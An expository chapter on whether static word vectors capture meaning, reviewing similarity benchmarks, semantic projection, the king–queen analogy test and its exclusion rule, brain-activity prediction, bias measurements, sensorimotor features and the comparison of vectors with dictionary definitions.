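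Three lists of English word pairs have become standard. WordSim-353, from 2002, mixes similarity and relatedness. MEN, with 3,000 pairs, measures relatedness. SimLex-999, from 2015, measures similarity alone, so "car" and "automobile" should score high and "car" and "road" low. Researchers still use WordSim-353, the oldest of the three. *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (2026), for example, splits it into similarity and relatedness parts and reports them separately.

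Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, compares the scores of older static vectors with those of current models that companies sell for turning text into vectors. The table shows word2vec, its count-based rival GloVe, and one of OpenAI's models:

| Vectors | SimLex-999 (similarity) | WordSim-353 (mixed) | MEN (relatedness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
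| text-embedding-3-large, given the word alone | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| text-embedding-3-large, given the word with a prompt | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The static vectors match human ratings of relatedness much better than ratings of similarity. Ranjan goes too far in explaining this by saying that co-occurrence captures relatedness but not similarity, since the correlation with the similarity ratings is 0.44, well above zero. But "cup" shares neighbours such as "drink", "hot" and "morning" with the related word "coffee" as well as with the similar word "mug", and a cosine does not distinguish the two relations.

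People do not agree perfectly with each other either. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) reports that two annotators who each rated all 3,000 pairs in MEN had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, and that the average of their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the published scores. The OpenAI model therefore matches general opinion on relatedness about as closely as two people's averaged ratings do, and word2vec came close more than ten years ago.

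The prompts in the last row of the table are short phrases, such as "meaning: dog" or "Represent the semantic concept: dog", that Ranjan used in place of the bare word. They raised one model, voyage-3, from −0.07 to 0.59 on SimLex-999. A low score can therefore mean that the researchers extracted the vector badly, not that the model lacks the information. Ranjan tried several phrasings and reported the best one for each model and list, which slightly inflates the prompted scores. The best SimLex-999 result in his comparison was 0.69, for a model from Cohere. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports 0.71 for vectors from a large language model that was first given 48 examples in its prompt, and 0.77 when the researchers compared the vectors by rank correlation instead of cosine.

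These newer scores are better, but they are weaker evidence for the distributional hypothesis than the old ones. Developers often train models for comparing texts on sentence pairs that people have labelled, and the companies behind the newer models do not disclose what they used. If the training data included human judgments about meaning, agreement with other human judgments is less surprising. Word2vec learned only from running text, so any agreement it achieves must come from how people use words.

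Similarity scores have two further limits. First, the size of a cosine means little outside its own embedding space. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, computed cosines for billions of word pairs and found that some large models give high values even to random pairs, while word2vec and GloVe separate related from unrelated pairs more clearly. Second, people's similarity ratings depend on the words of their language, not only on the things those words stand for. Multi-SimLex is a collection of ratings for 1,888 word pairs in 12 languages. *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings* (2025) points out that Spanish speakers rate the words for "bank" and "seat" as far more similar than speakers of the other languages do, because *banco* means both a bank and a bench.

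### Putting animals on a scale

The cosine between two word vectors is a single number, but people compare things in many respects. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are fairly close in size, less close in intelligence, and far apart in how dangerous they are to us. If word vectors captured only overall similarity, they would leave out much of what people know about dolphins.

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, looked for these separate respects in the directions of the space. Subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" gives an arrow that points from small to large. We can treat this arrow as a scale and see how far along it each animal's vector reaches:

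$$\text{size}(w)=\frac{w\cdot d}{|d|},\qquad d=\text{large}-\text{small}$$

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with "small" at (1, 2) and "large" at (4, 6). Then $d$ is (3, 4), and its length is 5.

| Animal | Vector | Calculation | Place on the size scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (1, 3) | (3 + 12)/5 | 3.0 |
| tiger | (7, 2) | (21 + 8)/5 | 5.8 |
| horse | (4, 5) | (12 + 20)/5 | 6.4 |
| elephant | (6, 5) | (18 + 20)/5 | 7.6 |

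The tiger and the horse are 4.2 apart in the plane, farther than the horse and the mouse, which are 3.6 apart. But on the size scale, the tiger and the horse are only 0.6 apart. An arrow from "safe" to "dangerous" would point in a different direction and could separate them again.

Grand and colleagues used GloVe vectors of 300 numbers, computed from about 42 billion words of web text. To make each scale less dependent on any one word, they chose three words for each end ("large", "big", "huge" and "small", "little", "tiny") and averaged the nine vector differences between the two ends. They tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by danger, clothing by cost or sports by speed. For each combination, about 25 people placed every item on a slider, and the researchers compared the average positions with the projections.

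The typical result was moderate. The median correlation was 0.47, which means that the projections accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. The researchers also counted how often the projection and the people agreed on which of two items had more of the feature. The median was 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The results differed widely between combinations:

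- First names by gender had a correlation of 0.94.
- In 32 of the 52 cases both measures were better than chance.
- Professions by location (indoors or outdoors) had a correlation of −0.12, and cities by cost −0.15.

People broadly agree on these ratings, so human disagreement does not explain the failures. When the researchers split the raters for each combination into halves, the two halves had a median correlation of 0.94. The vectors often do not reproduce these shared judgments, at least along a straight line.

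Grand and colleagues tested whether the successes came from a few extreme cases, such as "mouse", which often occurs near "tiny", and "whale", which often occurs near "huge". They removed the items with the highest and lowest ratings, ten in all, from the successful combinations, and the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Part of this fall was to be expected, because people also agreed less about the remaining items. When the researchers projected items onto the "large" words alone, or the "small" words alone, the median correlation was only 0.06, so the scale needs both ends.

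This is better evidence than the success of a trained probe, because nobody trained the method on people's ratings. But the researchers chose the words for the ends of each scale and decided which features to look for, so the study shows that the information is there for somebody who knows where to look. Grand and colleagues write that the knowledge is "explicitly represented" in the geometry of the vectors. By the tests for representation in the previous section, they have shown information and a match, but only the experimenters used the size scale in their experiment.

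Social scientists use the same technique to study societies. Arseniev-Koehler describes work by Garg and colleagues, who measured how strongly word vectors associate occupations with women or men. Their measurements had a correlation of about 0.9 with the share of women in those occupations in the US census. The way people usually write about nurses and carpenters was enough to produce this correlation, without anyone having to write down the percentages.

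A harder test is whether a vector can predict what somebody would apply a word to, which is one of the roles Lewis gave to meanings. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to write short definitions of concepts in their own words, and a language model turned each definition into a single vector. Definitions of the same concept had similar vectors even when the researchers deleted the word being defined. They then used the vectors to predict which things each person would count as examples of a concept. The predictions were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and a maximum of about 89 per cent set by the consistency of the answers. The vectors therefore achieved a third of the possible improvement over guessing. Some of the shortfall may be due to the definitions rather than the vectors, because a short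 definition leaves out much of what guides a person's use of a word.

### King, man, woman and queen

The best-known result about word vectors is that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". This seems to show that the step from male to female is the same for kings as for ordinary people, and that the program has separated royalty from sex.

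Mikolov and colleagues turned the idea into a large test in 2013. Each question gives two words with some relation and the first word of another pair, and asks for the missing fourth word. For the question "man is to woman as king is to what?", the program computes

$$x=\text{king}-\text{man}+\text{woman}$$

and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with $x$. The researchers wrote lists of pairs by hand and combined them. From 68 American cities and their states, for example, they made about 2,500 questions of the form "Chicago is to Illinois as Stockton is to what?" In all there were 8,869 questions about facts and word meanings, and 10,675 about grammar, such as "think is to thinking as read is to what?" Only the exact word counted as correct.

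Their best vectors, with 1,000 numbers for each word and a training corpus of 6 billion words, got 65.6 per cent right. Guessing from a vocabulary of up to a million words would have got almost none right. Some of the answers they printed are good, such as "Japan is to sushi as Germany is to bratwurst", and some of the mistakes are understandable. The vectors gave "tapas" as France's counterpart to sushi and, with copper and Cu as the model, "plutonium" as the chemical symbol for uranium.

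But in the published procedure, the program discards the three words of the question before it looks for the nearest word, a rule that popular accounts usually leave out. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the rule and repeated the test with his own word2vec vectors. In 93 per cent of the questions, the nearest word was now the third word, which in the royal example is "king". In another 5 per cent it was the second word, "woman".

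An invented example with two numbers for each word shows how the rule can produce the right answer. Let "man" be (2, 9), "woman" (3, 9), "king" (6, 8) and "queen" (6, 5). The step from "man" to "woman" is (1, 0), and adding it to "king" gives $x$ = (7, 8). The cosine of $x$ with "king" is 0.997 and with "queen" 0.988, so the true answer to the sum is "king". If we bar "king", the program returns "queen", as long as no other word is closer. Yet the step from "king" to "queen" is (0, −3), which is three times as long as the step from "man" to "woman" and at right angles to it. The program answers correctly because "queen" is near "king", even though the two steps are unrelated.

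Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers is reasonable enough, since a person solving the puzzle would rule them out too, as Linzen remarks. But the exclusion accounts for part of the success, which people have taken as evidence about the geometry of the vectors.

To test how much the step between the first pair of words contributes, Linzen tried methods that ignore that pair. One returns the nearest neighbour of the third word. This got 70 per cent of plurals right, because the closest word to a singular noun like "banana" is usually its plural. Even subtracting the step instead of adding it got 45 per cent of plurals right. He also reversed the questions. If the step from city to state is the same everywhere, going from state to city should be just as easy, but accuracy fell from 69 to 17 per cent, partly because a state has many cities and only one counted as correct.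 For well-known capitals and their countries, where there is one answer in each direction, accuracy fell from 90 to 53 per cent.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same dependence on closeness in two other methods that score better than the original. They argue that equal steps between vectors are a poor model of how words are related and a poor way to test a set of vectors.

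The barring rule has also misled people about prejudice. Researchers and journalists have often quoted "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as proof that vectors are sexist. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the program could not have answered "doctor", because "doctor" was in the question. They ran several famous examples with and without the rule on the standard word2vec vectors:

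| Question | Question words barred | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

An answer of "nurse" is not evidence of bias in the vectors if a rule forbids the answer "doctor". When Nissim and colleagues lifted this rule, accuracy on the full set of analogy questions fell from 74 to 21 per cent. They do not conclude that the vectors are free of bias. Other methods show that the vectors contain plenty, and the census comparison suggests one reason why.

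Despite these criticisms, the step from the first word to the second does carry information about which neighbour of the third word to choose, though the step is not the same every time. In Linzen's experiments, the full method averaged 60 per cent correct with one set of vectors, while choosing the third word's nearest neighbour averaged about 24 per cent. With vectors from a narrower window of two words on each side, the averages were 53 and about 11 per cent. The step is more informative for some relations than for others. The nearest-neighbour method was poor at superlatives such as "bad" and "worst", so correct answers there are better evidence of a regular step than correct plurals are. Nissim and colleagues also found that a variant of the calculation that multiplies cosines got 47 per cent right even when no words were excluded as answers.

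A more careful test would measure the steps directly. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) proposes two scores for this. The first measures how nearly parallel the steps are for all the pairs in a relation, such as France to Paris and China to Beijing. But this score can be high just because all the countries lie in one part of the space and all the capitals in another. The step from China to Paris then points in much the same direction as the step from China to Beijing. The second score therefore compares the correct pairs with mismatched ones. The vectors hold information about which capital belongs to which country, and not just which words are capitals, only if the steps for the correct pairs are more nearly parallel.

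The analogy test has become less important as models have changed. Mahajan and colleagues ran it in 2025 on a newer set of questions, excluding the words in each question as possible answers. Word2vec got 32 per cent right, GloVe 35 per cent, and OpenAI's ada-002 model 41 per cent. Vectors from the last layer of Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, got 5 per cent. This low score doesn't show that Llama 3 has less information about kings and queens than word2vec does, because the researchers gave it single words without any context, and its last layer prepares the prediction of the next word. A model can evidently hold information about a relation without representing it as equal steps between isolated words.

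### Colour words and people born blind

People often mention size and danger. Text also contains many traces of how things look, though this is less obvious. For example, writers describe sunsets that turn from yellow to orange to red, but seldom from yellow to blue to red.

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took language models trained only on text and compared the arrangement of their vectors for colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The two arrangements matched better than chance would predict, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. How well a colour matched depended partly on how people use its name, such as how much it tends to occur in set phrases.

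Grand and colleagues cite several studies in which people blind from birth knew which colours are similar and could distinguish verbs of sight as close in meaning as "look", "see" and "glance". They suggest that patterns of word use may be enough for learning some facts about perception.

The studies show that a person can learn these facts without seeing, but it is less clear that she learns them from patterns of words. A blind woman can also ask questions, handle objects, and reason about what she hears. A 2019 experiment by Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny suggests that reasoning matters a good deal. They asked blind and sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and texture. They disagreed most about colour, although sighted people found colour the easiest property to put into words. If the blind participants had simply absorbed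 descriptions such as "elephants are grey", the groups should have agreed most about colour. The blind participants seem instead to have worked out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is and where it lives.

Knowing that orange lies between red and yellow is also different from being able to recognise orange. Grand and colleagues similarly say that the vectors they studied place "elephant" above "mouse" on a scale of size, but have no connection with what elephants look like or with what it is for one thing to be bigger than another. Grand and colleagues also suggest that vectors should hold less information about one of the senses if speakers describe it inconsistently or seldom write about it. Text does preserve some sensory and bodily features much worse than others.

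### Predicting brain activity

People's knowledge of words is stored in the brain, so some researchers have compared word vectors directly with brain activity. In *Reconstructing meaning from bits of information*, a Finnish experiment, participants lay in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain. They were given clues to an object they were to think of, but did not see it. For an elephant, the clues might be "has a trunk" and "lives in Africa".

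*Reconstructing meaning from bits of information* used word2vec vectors from a large collection of Finnish web text. For each small region $v$ of the brain, a program looked for weights $b$ that would turn an object's vector $w$ into the activity measured there:

$$\text{activity}_v \approx b_{v0}+\sum_k b_{vk}\,w_k$$

The researchers left out two objects, fit the weights to all the others, and predicted the patterns for those two. In tests of this kind, a prediction usually counts as correct if the two predicted patterns fit their own objects better than each other's, so guessing is right half the time. The researchers identified objects that the participants had only heard about through clues. Predictions were best when they drew on a rich set of the object's features, including some that no clue had mentioned, so the participants' brains had apparently filled those in.

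A successful prediction does not show that the vector and the brain have the same content, because it can be made with much less in common. Suppose an experiment uses 30 animals and 30 tools, and the brain responds differently to the two groups. A program given only each object's category will be right whenever the two left-out objects come from different groups, which is true of 51 per cent of pairs. On the remaining pairs it chooses at random and is right half the time, so its score will be about 75 per cent, although it has no information that distinguishes a horse from a mouse. To show that the vectors capture more than category, researchers would have to leave out two animals at a time and check that the vectors do better than a plain list of categories.

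Even very fine predictions of brain activity are only evidence that the word vectors and the activity carry some of the same information. Like a probe's success, they do not show that the brain uses it. A railway timetable predicts when the windows of a house beside the line will rattle, because both depend on the trains, but the rattling represents nothing. Word vectors and brain activity could be connected in a similar way, since what people know about elephants partly determines what they write about them and also affects their brains when they hear the clues. The program also fits the weights to the scans, so it can use whichever parts of the vector happen to vary with the brain's response and ignore the rest.

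## What do word vectors get wrong?

Some errors in word vectors come from the particular corpus used. Others appear in every set of word vectors because they come from the way programs compute them. An error of the second kind may only make the vectors less accurate, or it may show that they lack something any record of meaning would need.

### Opposites

People write about hot and cold soup, water, weather and drinks, so "hot" and "cold" appear near many of the same words. Training gives such words similar vectors, so opposites often end up close together. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues (2016) showed that in a set of GloVe vectors, the closest word to "east" was "west", and the five closest to "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". A search engine that relied on these vectors might offer expensive hotels to someone looking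 for an inexpensive one.

The vectors for opposites can be close and still be distinguishable. Suppose that "hot" is (5, 1) and "cold" is (5, −1). Their cosine is 24/26, or about 0.92, because they share the large first number, but the second number separates them. Results from Grand and colleagues suggest that real vectors are somewhat like this. Their line from "small" to "large" put animals in roughly the same order as people did, whereas the "large" words alone were almost useless. The information about size was mostly in the difference between the opposites, which contributes little to a cosine.

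"Hot" and "cold" are alike in most respects, since both describe temperature, so their vectors can have a high cosine even though the words are opposites. A high cosine is therefore not a reliable sign that two words are synonyms, but the vectors can still represent the difference between the words. Mrkšić and colleagues reduced the problem by using ready-made lists of synonyms and opposites and moving the vectors of known opposites apart.

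### Several senses in one vector

A static table has one row for each spelling, so the row for "bank" has to serve for banks of rivers and banks that lend money. Mickus, Bernard and Paperno (2020), in *What Meaning-Form Correlation Has to Compose With*, cite a finding by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues that the vector of such a word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. If the two senses of "bank" are equally common and at right angles to each other, the blend has a cosine of 0.71 with each. But if nine uses in ten are about money, the cosine with the river sense falls to

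$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.9^2+0.1^2}}\approx 0.11$$

and somebody who inspected the nearest neighbours of "bank" would probably see no rivers at all.

An engineer could give each sense its own row, but would first have to decide how many senses there are. Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, separates unrelated senses, such as a school for children and a school of fish, from related ones, such as the school that burned down and the school that hired a new teacher. Related senses have no clear boundaries between them, and people can group a word's uses in many ways. Emerson quotes the lexicographer Sue Atkins as saying "I don't believe in word senses".

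Blending a word's senses into a single vector loses information, especially about the rarer senses. The vector still represents meaning, just as a dictionary entry that ran the two senses of "bank" together would still be about what "bank" means.

### Entailment and negation

Someone who knows the words "beagle", "dog" and "cat" knows that a beagle must be a dog and can't be a cat, but similarity scores between word vectors don't distinguish these relations. Lake and Murphy, in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, looked up the nearest neighbours of "dog" in vectors trained on 630 billion words with the continuous bag of words method. "Canine" had a cosine of 0.74 with "dog", "beagle" 0.72 and "cat" 0.71. Every dog is a canine, only some dogs are beagles, and no dog is a cat, yet the three scores are almost the same. In the static vectors of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018,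 "dog" was closer to "cat" (0.44) and "horse" (0.42) than to "animal" (0.38).

Even with a better corpus, cosine could not show that "beagle" implies "dog" but not the reverse, because it is symmetrical and gives the same value in both directions. Researchers have therefore tried asymmetric measures. One idea is that a general word should occur in every context where a more specific word occurs, so that the contexts of "lion" would be a subset of the contexts of "animal". Emerson reports Laura Rimell's objection that "mane" is a likely neighbour of "lion" but not of "animal". Writers choose a word as specific as the occasion requires, and someone describing a mane will usually say "lion".

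Emerson suggests representing a word by a region of the space instead of a point. The region for "beagle" could then lie inside the region for "dog", whereas one point cannot lie inside another. A separate program could also be trained to recognise entailments from the vectors. Either way, the table needs an addition before it can do this part of the job Lewis gave to meanings. For anyone who agrees with Lewis about that job, this is a more serious criticism than inaccuracy.

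Negation causes similar trouble when a program represents a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words. Suppose for simplicity that all the vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other. "The soup is hot" has four words, and "the soup is not hot" has the same four and one more. The cosine between the two sums is

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt4\,\sqrt5}\approx 0.89$$

"The soup is very hot" also scores 0.89, so by this measure contradicting a sentence changes it as much as strengthening it. "Not" has a vector, but the word reverses the meaning of the rest of the sentence, and adding the same vector to every sentence cannot do that. The problem is mainly with adding the vectors. A program with a better way of combining words could use the same vector for "not" as a signal to treat the other words differently.

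### Facts and prejudices

Word vectors also contain much that is not obviously meaning. The best-known evidence comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), in which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan presented a set of association tests modelled on a psychological experiment. The experiment measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words, and insects with unpleasant ones, than the other way round.

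In place of reaction times, Caliskan and colleagues used cosines. For each word $w$, they took its average cosine with a list of pleasant words $A$ and subtracted its average cosine with a list of unpleasant words $B$:

$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

They then compared the flowers $X$ with the insects $Y$:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all the flowers and insects}}$$

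A $d$ of 0 means no difference, and the largest possible value is about 2. With GloVe vectors from a huge collection of web pages, $d$ was 1.50 for flowers and insects. It was 1.41 when first names common among white Americans replaced the flowers and first names common among Black Americans replaced the insects.

A program that counts neighbouring words cannot separate what a word means from what people happen to say about the things the word refers to. "Wasp" occurs near "nasty" because many people dislike wasps, but someone who loves them can still use the word correctly.

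People disagree about where meaning stops and knowledge of the world begins, so it is hard to say how much of this is an error. Lake and Murphy describe positions ranging from the view that "dog" means only the property of being a dog to the view that there is no boundary. In their example, a woman says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, then explains that Fred is her dog. To understand her, the listener has to know that dogs need feeding and letting out. If that knowledge is part of the meaning of "dog", a vector should reflect it.

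Nobody, however, would say that unpleasantness is part of what a first name means. The vector accurately records how people write, but we would be wrong to read it as a record of the name's meaning. A company would make this mistake, and harm applicants, if it used the vector to compare job applications with descriptions of a pleasant colleague. The result shows that vectors represent meaning mixed with other things, with nothing to mark which is which.

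### Smells, textures and movements

Some knowledge is missing because people rarely write it down. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on the same scales that people had used. The questions included how much one experiences a flower by smelling it and how much one experiences it through movements of the torso.

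People differ in their ratings too, so the researchers used agreement between pairs of people as a benchmark. For each model and feature, they tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

| Kind of feature | Examples | Comparisons with no evidence that the model did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | pleasantness, excitement, size | 16 of 28 |
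| Sensory | smell, touch, hearing | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | hand and arm, foot and leg | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes in the last two rows. Unlike GPT-3.5, it had learned from images as well as text, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest for features that correlate with vision in people's ratings. This fits the idea that images supplied information missing from the text. But the two models also differ in other ways, and Xu and colleagues had little access to the details of how the companies trained them.

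These ratings come from whole language models, so they are only indirect evidence about word vectors, but they do suggest a limit on what any program can extract from text. Xu and colleagues think the models may have done worst on movements because people seldom describe them. For example, a recipe tells the cook to peel an orange but not how to move her thumbs.

Further training can bring a language model's ratings of words closer to people's. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They used the model's ratings of each word for the senses and parts of the body to calculate which words were alike, then did the same with people's ratings. The correlation between the two results was only 0.19. Training the model on people's ratings of English words raised it to 0.72,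 and training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. Training on questions and answers about similar material helped much less.

A model trained on human ratings will give more humanlike ratings. But Wu and colleagues tested the model on a separate set of words. Training on the Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, also improved its ratings for movement. A few thousand ratings cannot have taught the model how much the torso is involved in experiencing a word it was never trained to rate. Much of that information was probably already in the model, and the training taught it how to express it on a rating scale.

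Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar contrast with abstract words such as "justice". They asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever properties or situations came to mind for each word. The models produced more verbal associations than people did, and fewer feelings and other inner states. When models were compared with people on which words call up which kinds of property, the best correlation was 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better. But when the models were asked directly to rate words for such features, the best one came within about 0.1 of the human level.

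The 0.97 figure compares group averages, so a single person would also score below it. But the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people, which random variation would not explain. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models contain much of the information but do not use it as people do when they produce words freely.

### Vectors and definitions

If word vectors and dictionary definitions both record what words mean, then words with similar vectors should have similar definitions. The linguist Timothee Mickus has tested this prediction in more than one way.

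In a talk on his doctoral thesis, *On the Status of Word Embeddings as Implementations of the Distributional Hypothesis*, Mickus measured the distance between two definitions by counting the words that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. "The fifth day of the week" (Thursday) and "the sixth day of the week" (Friday) are one step apart. "A mechanical device to make a task easier" (tool) is eight steps from either. He then calculated how well these distances correlated with the distances between the words' vectors, over all pairs of words.

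Word2vec vectors hardly correlated with the definitions. In English, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian, the statistically significant correlations ranged from about −0.04 to 0.09, depending on the language and the distance measure. Control vectors that encode only a word's spelling did even worse, so the agreement between word2vec and the definitions was tiny but probably real.

The earlier work with Bernard and Paperno suggests that much of the fault lies in how definitions are compared. They looked at the hundred pairs of English words with the worst mismatch, and all of them had short definitions that just give a synonym, such as "pilot: a steersman". The definition in an entry like "cot: a bed" would be only one word away from that, as close as Thursday is to Friday. Mickus and colleagues also found that the cosine distance between vectors matched people's similarity ratings better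 than the straight-line distance did, but matched the definitions worse, which is another reason to suspect the measure of definitions.

*Semeval-2022 Task 1* (Mickus, van Deemter and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2022 contest that avoided the problem of measuring distances between definitions. Teams trained programs to turn a word's vector into its definition, or the definition into the vector. Given the vector for "cod", for example, a program should produce something about a bottom-dwelling fish of cold seas. If vectors and definitions contain the same information, both translations should be possible.

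The results were poor. One team judged 200 of the definitions its program had written and found 52 per cent irrelevant and another 23.5 per cent too vague. When programs had to produce English word2vec vectors from definitions, the best entry by one measure produced vectors closer to 23 per cent of the other test words than to the right one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. But the conditions were hard. The vectors came from about a billion words of text per language, which is little by current standards, and the automatic scoring was so unreliable that the string ", or ." sometimes scored higher than most real attempts. Mickus and colleagues concluded that the question remained unsolved.

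A program can also succeed for the wrong reason. Mickus (2023), in *Distributional, yes—but semantics?*, reports a check of 800 definitions written by a later program, which was given each word in a sentence. In 36.5 per cent of them, the program had relied on the form of the word. For example, it defined "clacky" as "resembling or characteristic of clacking", which it could do without any information about what clacking is.

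Mickus, in *Comparing Embeddings and Definitions*, uses astronomy to illustrate two ways vectors and definitions might be related. They could be equivalent, as descriptions of planetary motion that put the sun or the earth at the centre can be mathematically equivalent. Or they could conflict, as Newton's and Einstein's theories do when they predict different orbits for Mercury, so that at least one must be wrong. Vectors and definitions might also differ because they record different parts of what people know. A definition of "dog" states what makes something a dog and need not mention leashes, while a vector reflects whatever people tend to write about dogs. A strong correlation between the two would have been impressive evidence that both record meaning, but the weak one is poor evidence that either doesn't, particularly with so crude a measure.

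### Knives, forks and apple trains

Lake and Murphy (2021) approach the question from psychology. They accept that vectors model similarity between words fairly well, and ask what else a theory of word meaning in the mind would have to explain. They list five things, illustrated by a family dinner at which someone notices that a knife is dirty, says so, asks for a butter knife and gets one. The table gives the five items, with a reason why static vectors are not enough for each.

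| What people do with words | One of their examples | What the vectors lack |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what they perceive, and understand such descriptions | "That knife is in the wrong place." | A connection between the word and the look of a knife |
| Choose words to suit their goals | "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter." | Goals, and a way to get from a goal to a word |
| Respond to requests | "Pick up the knife carefully." | A connection between words and actions |
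| Make and understand new combinations | "The apple train left the orchard." | A rule for how the two words modify each other |
| Change their beliefs because of what they hear | "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals." | Beliefs, and a way to revise them |

Word vectors have difficulty with new combinations of words. An apartment dog is a dog that suits life in an apartment, and an apple train presumably carries apples. Adding the vectors for "apple" and "train" gives a point somewhere between fruit and railways, which doesn't specify how the train and the apples are related. People work that out from what they know about orchards and freight.

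Word vectors are also hard to correct with a single statement. A person who reads that dolphins are mammals can stop believing that they are fish. Word vectors are fixed once training ends, and retraining them with that sentence added to the corpus would barely change them.

Lake and Murphy think that a word's meaning in the mind is a pointer to a concept, which is connected to perception, action and the rest of what a person knows. Their list is a fair test of that sort of theory, and vectors on their own fail it. But the list tests something closer to understanding a word than to storing its meaning. A printed dictionary stores meanings, and it cannot ask for a butter knife either. A table of vectors could fail every item on the list and still represent something that speakers know.

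### "Words don't refer, speakers do"

Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, go further and argue that some of these supposed failures are not failures. They distinguish what an expression means in general from what a speaker means by it on one occasion. In their example, "The red cat is chasing a mouse", the cat may have orange fur or may have been painted red. In the right circumstances, a speaker could even use the sentence for a red car that is following a motorbike. But the expression still limits what a speaker can reasonably use it for.

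Westera and Boleda take the meaning of an expression to be whatever stays the same through all its uses and gives a listener a starting point for working out what the speaker means. They doubt that any definition covers all the uses. The uses have in common only that they are uses of the same expression, so the simplest theory is that the meaning is an abstraction over all of them. A word vector is such an abstraction. This is the strong reading of the distributional hypothesis, which they openly accept.

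Reference, truth and entailment then belong to what speakers mean. A speaker refers to a particular cat, and what she says about it is true or false. Being a cat entails being an animal, but this is a fact about cats. The vector for "cat" is about the word "cat", and being the word "cat" does not entail being the word "animal". On this view, an engineer who adjusts vectors to reflect entailments makes them more useful for one task but worse as a model of meaning.

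If a word's meaning is an abstraction over all its uses, and the uses of "bank" and "school" don't divide neatly into senses, then a single vector for each word is appropriate. This view doesn't help with opposites, though. "Hot" and "cold" contribute different things to almost every sentence, so a measure that rates them nearly identical misses a difference in what the words mean, rather than in what speakers use them to mean. Nor does the view settle what to do about prejudice. A word's uses include unkind ones, and the view still has to be supplemented with an explanation of why an insult's contempt seems to be part of its meaning while a first name's bad associations do not.

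Emerson sets a more demanding goal, to characterise the meanings of all the utterances in a language. Among other things, he wants a theory to account for vagueness. In an experiment by the linguist William Labov, people named drawings of cups, mugs and bowls. They agreed about the typical ones but were inconsistent about those that were wide for a cup and narrow for a bowl. Westera and Boleda can say that this variation is part of how people use "cup", and so belongs in the abstraction, but a single vector does not record it. If half of one word's uses lie at 0 degrees and half at 90, and all of another's lie at 45, the two words have the same average direction, though anyone who heard the first would have much more to work out. So the usual kind of vector does not fully summarise even what Westera and Boleda want it to. They could adopt Emerson's regions and keep their main argument, since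 it does not depend on the abstraction being a point.

Emerson also requires a theory to represent the relation between general and specific words, such as "animal" and "dog". The disagreement is deeper here. Someone who insists that Rex is a beagle but not a dog seems to have misunderstood a word, whatever she is trying to say. If an expression's meaning limits what speakers can use it for, as Westera and Boleda agree, then the limits on "beagle" should fall inside the limits on "dog", and that would be a fact about the expressions. They would probably answer that people also call a stuffed toy or a cartoon character a beagle, so no such limit holds for all uses. Whether that is convincing depends on whether we may set such uses aside and speak of a word's literal use, as most theories of meaning do.

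Even if Westera and Boleda are right, entailment and reference still need explaining, and the explanation will have to start from the vector. In the systems they describe, a network combines word vectors with a picture to find the object a speaker has in mind. The vector for "cat" can only help if it carries some information about which things people call cats. A theory must therefore still connect words to the world, as Emerson demands, though other parts of the system may make most of that connection.

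### What contextual embeddings have changed

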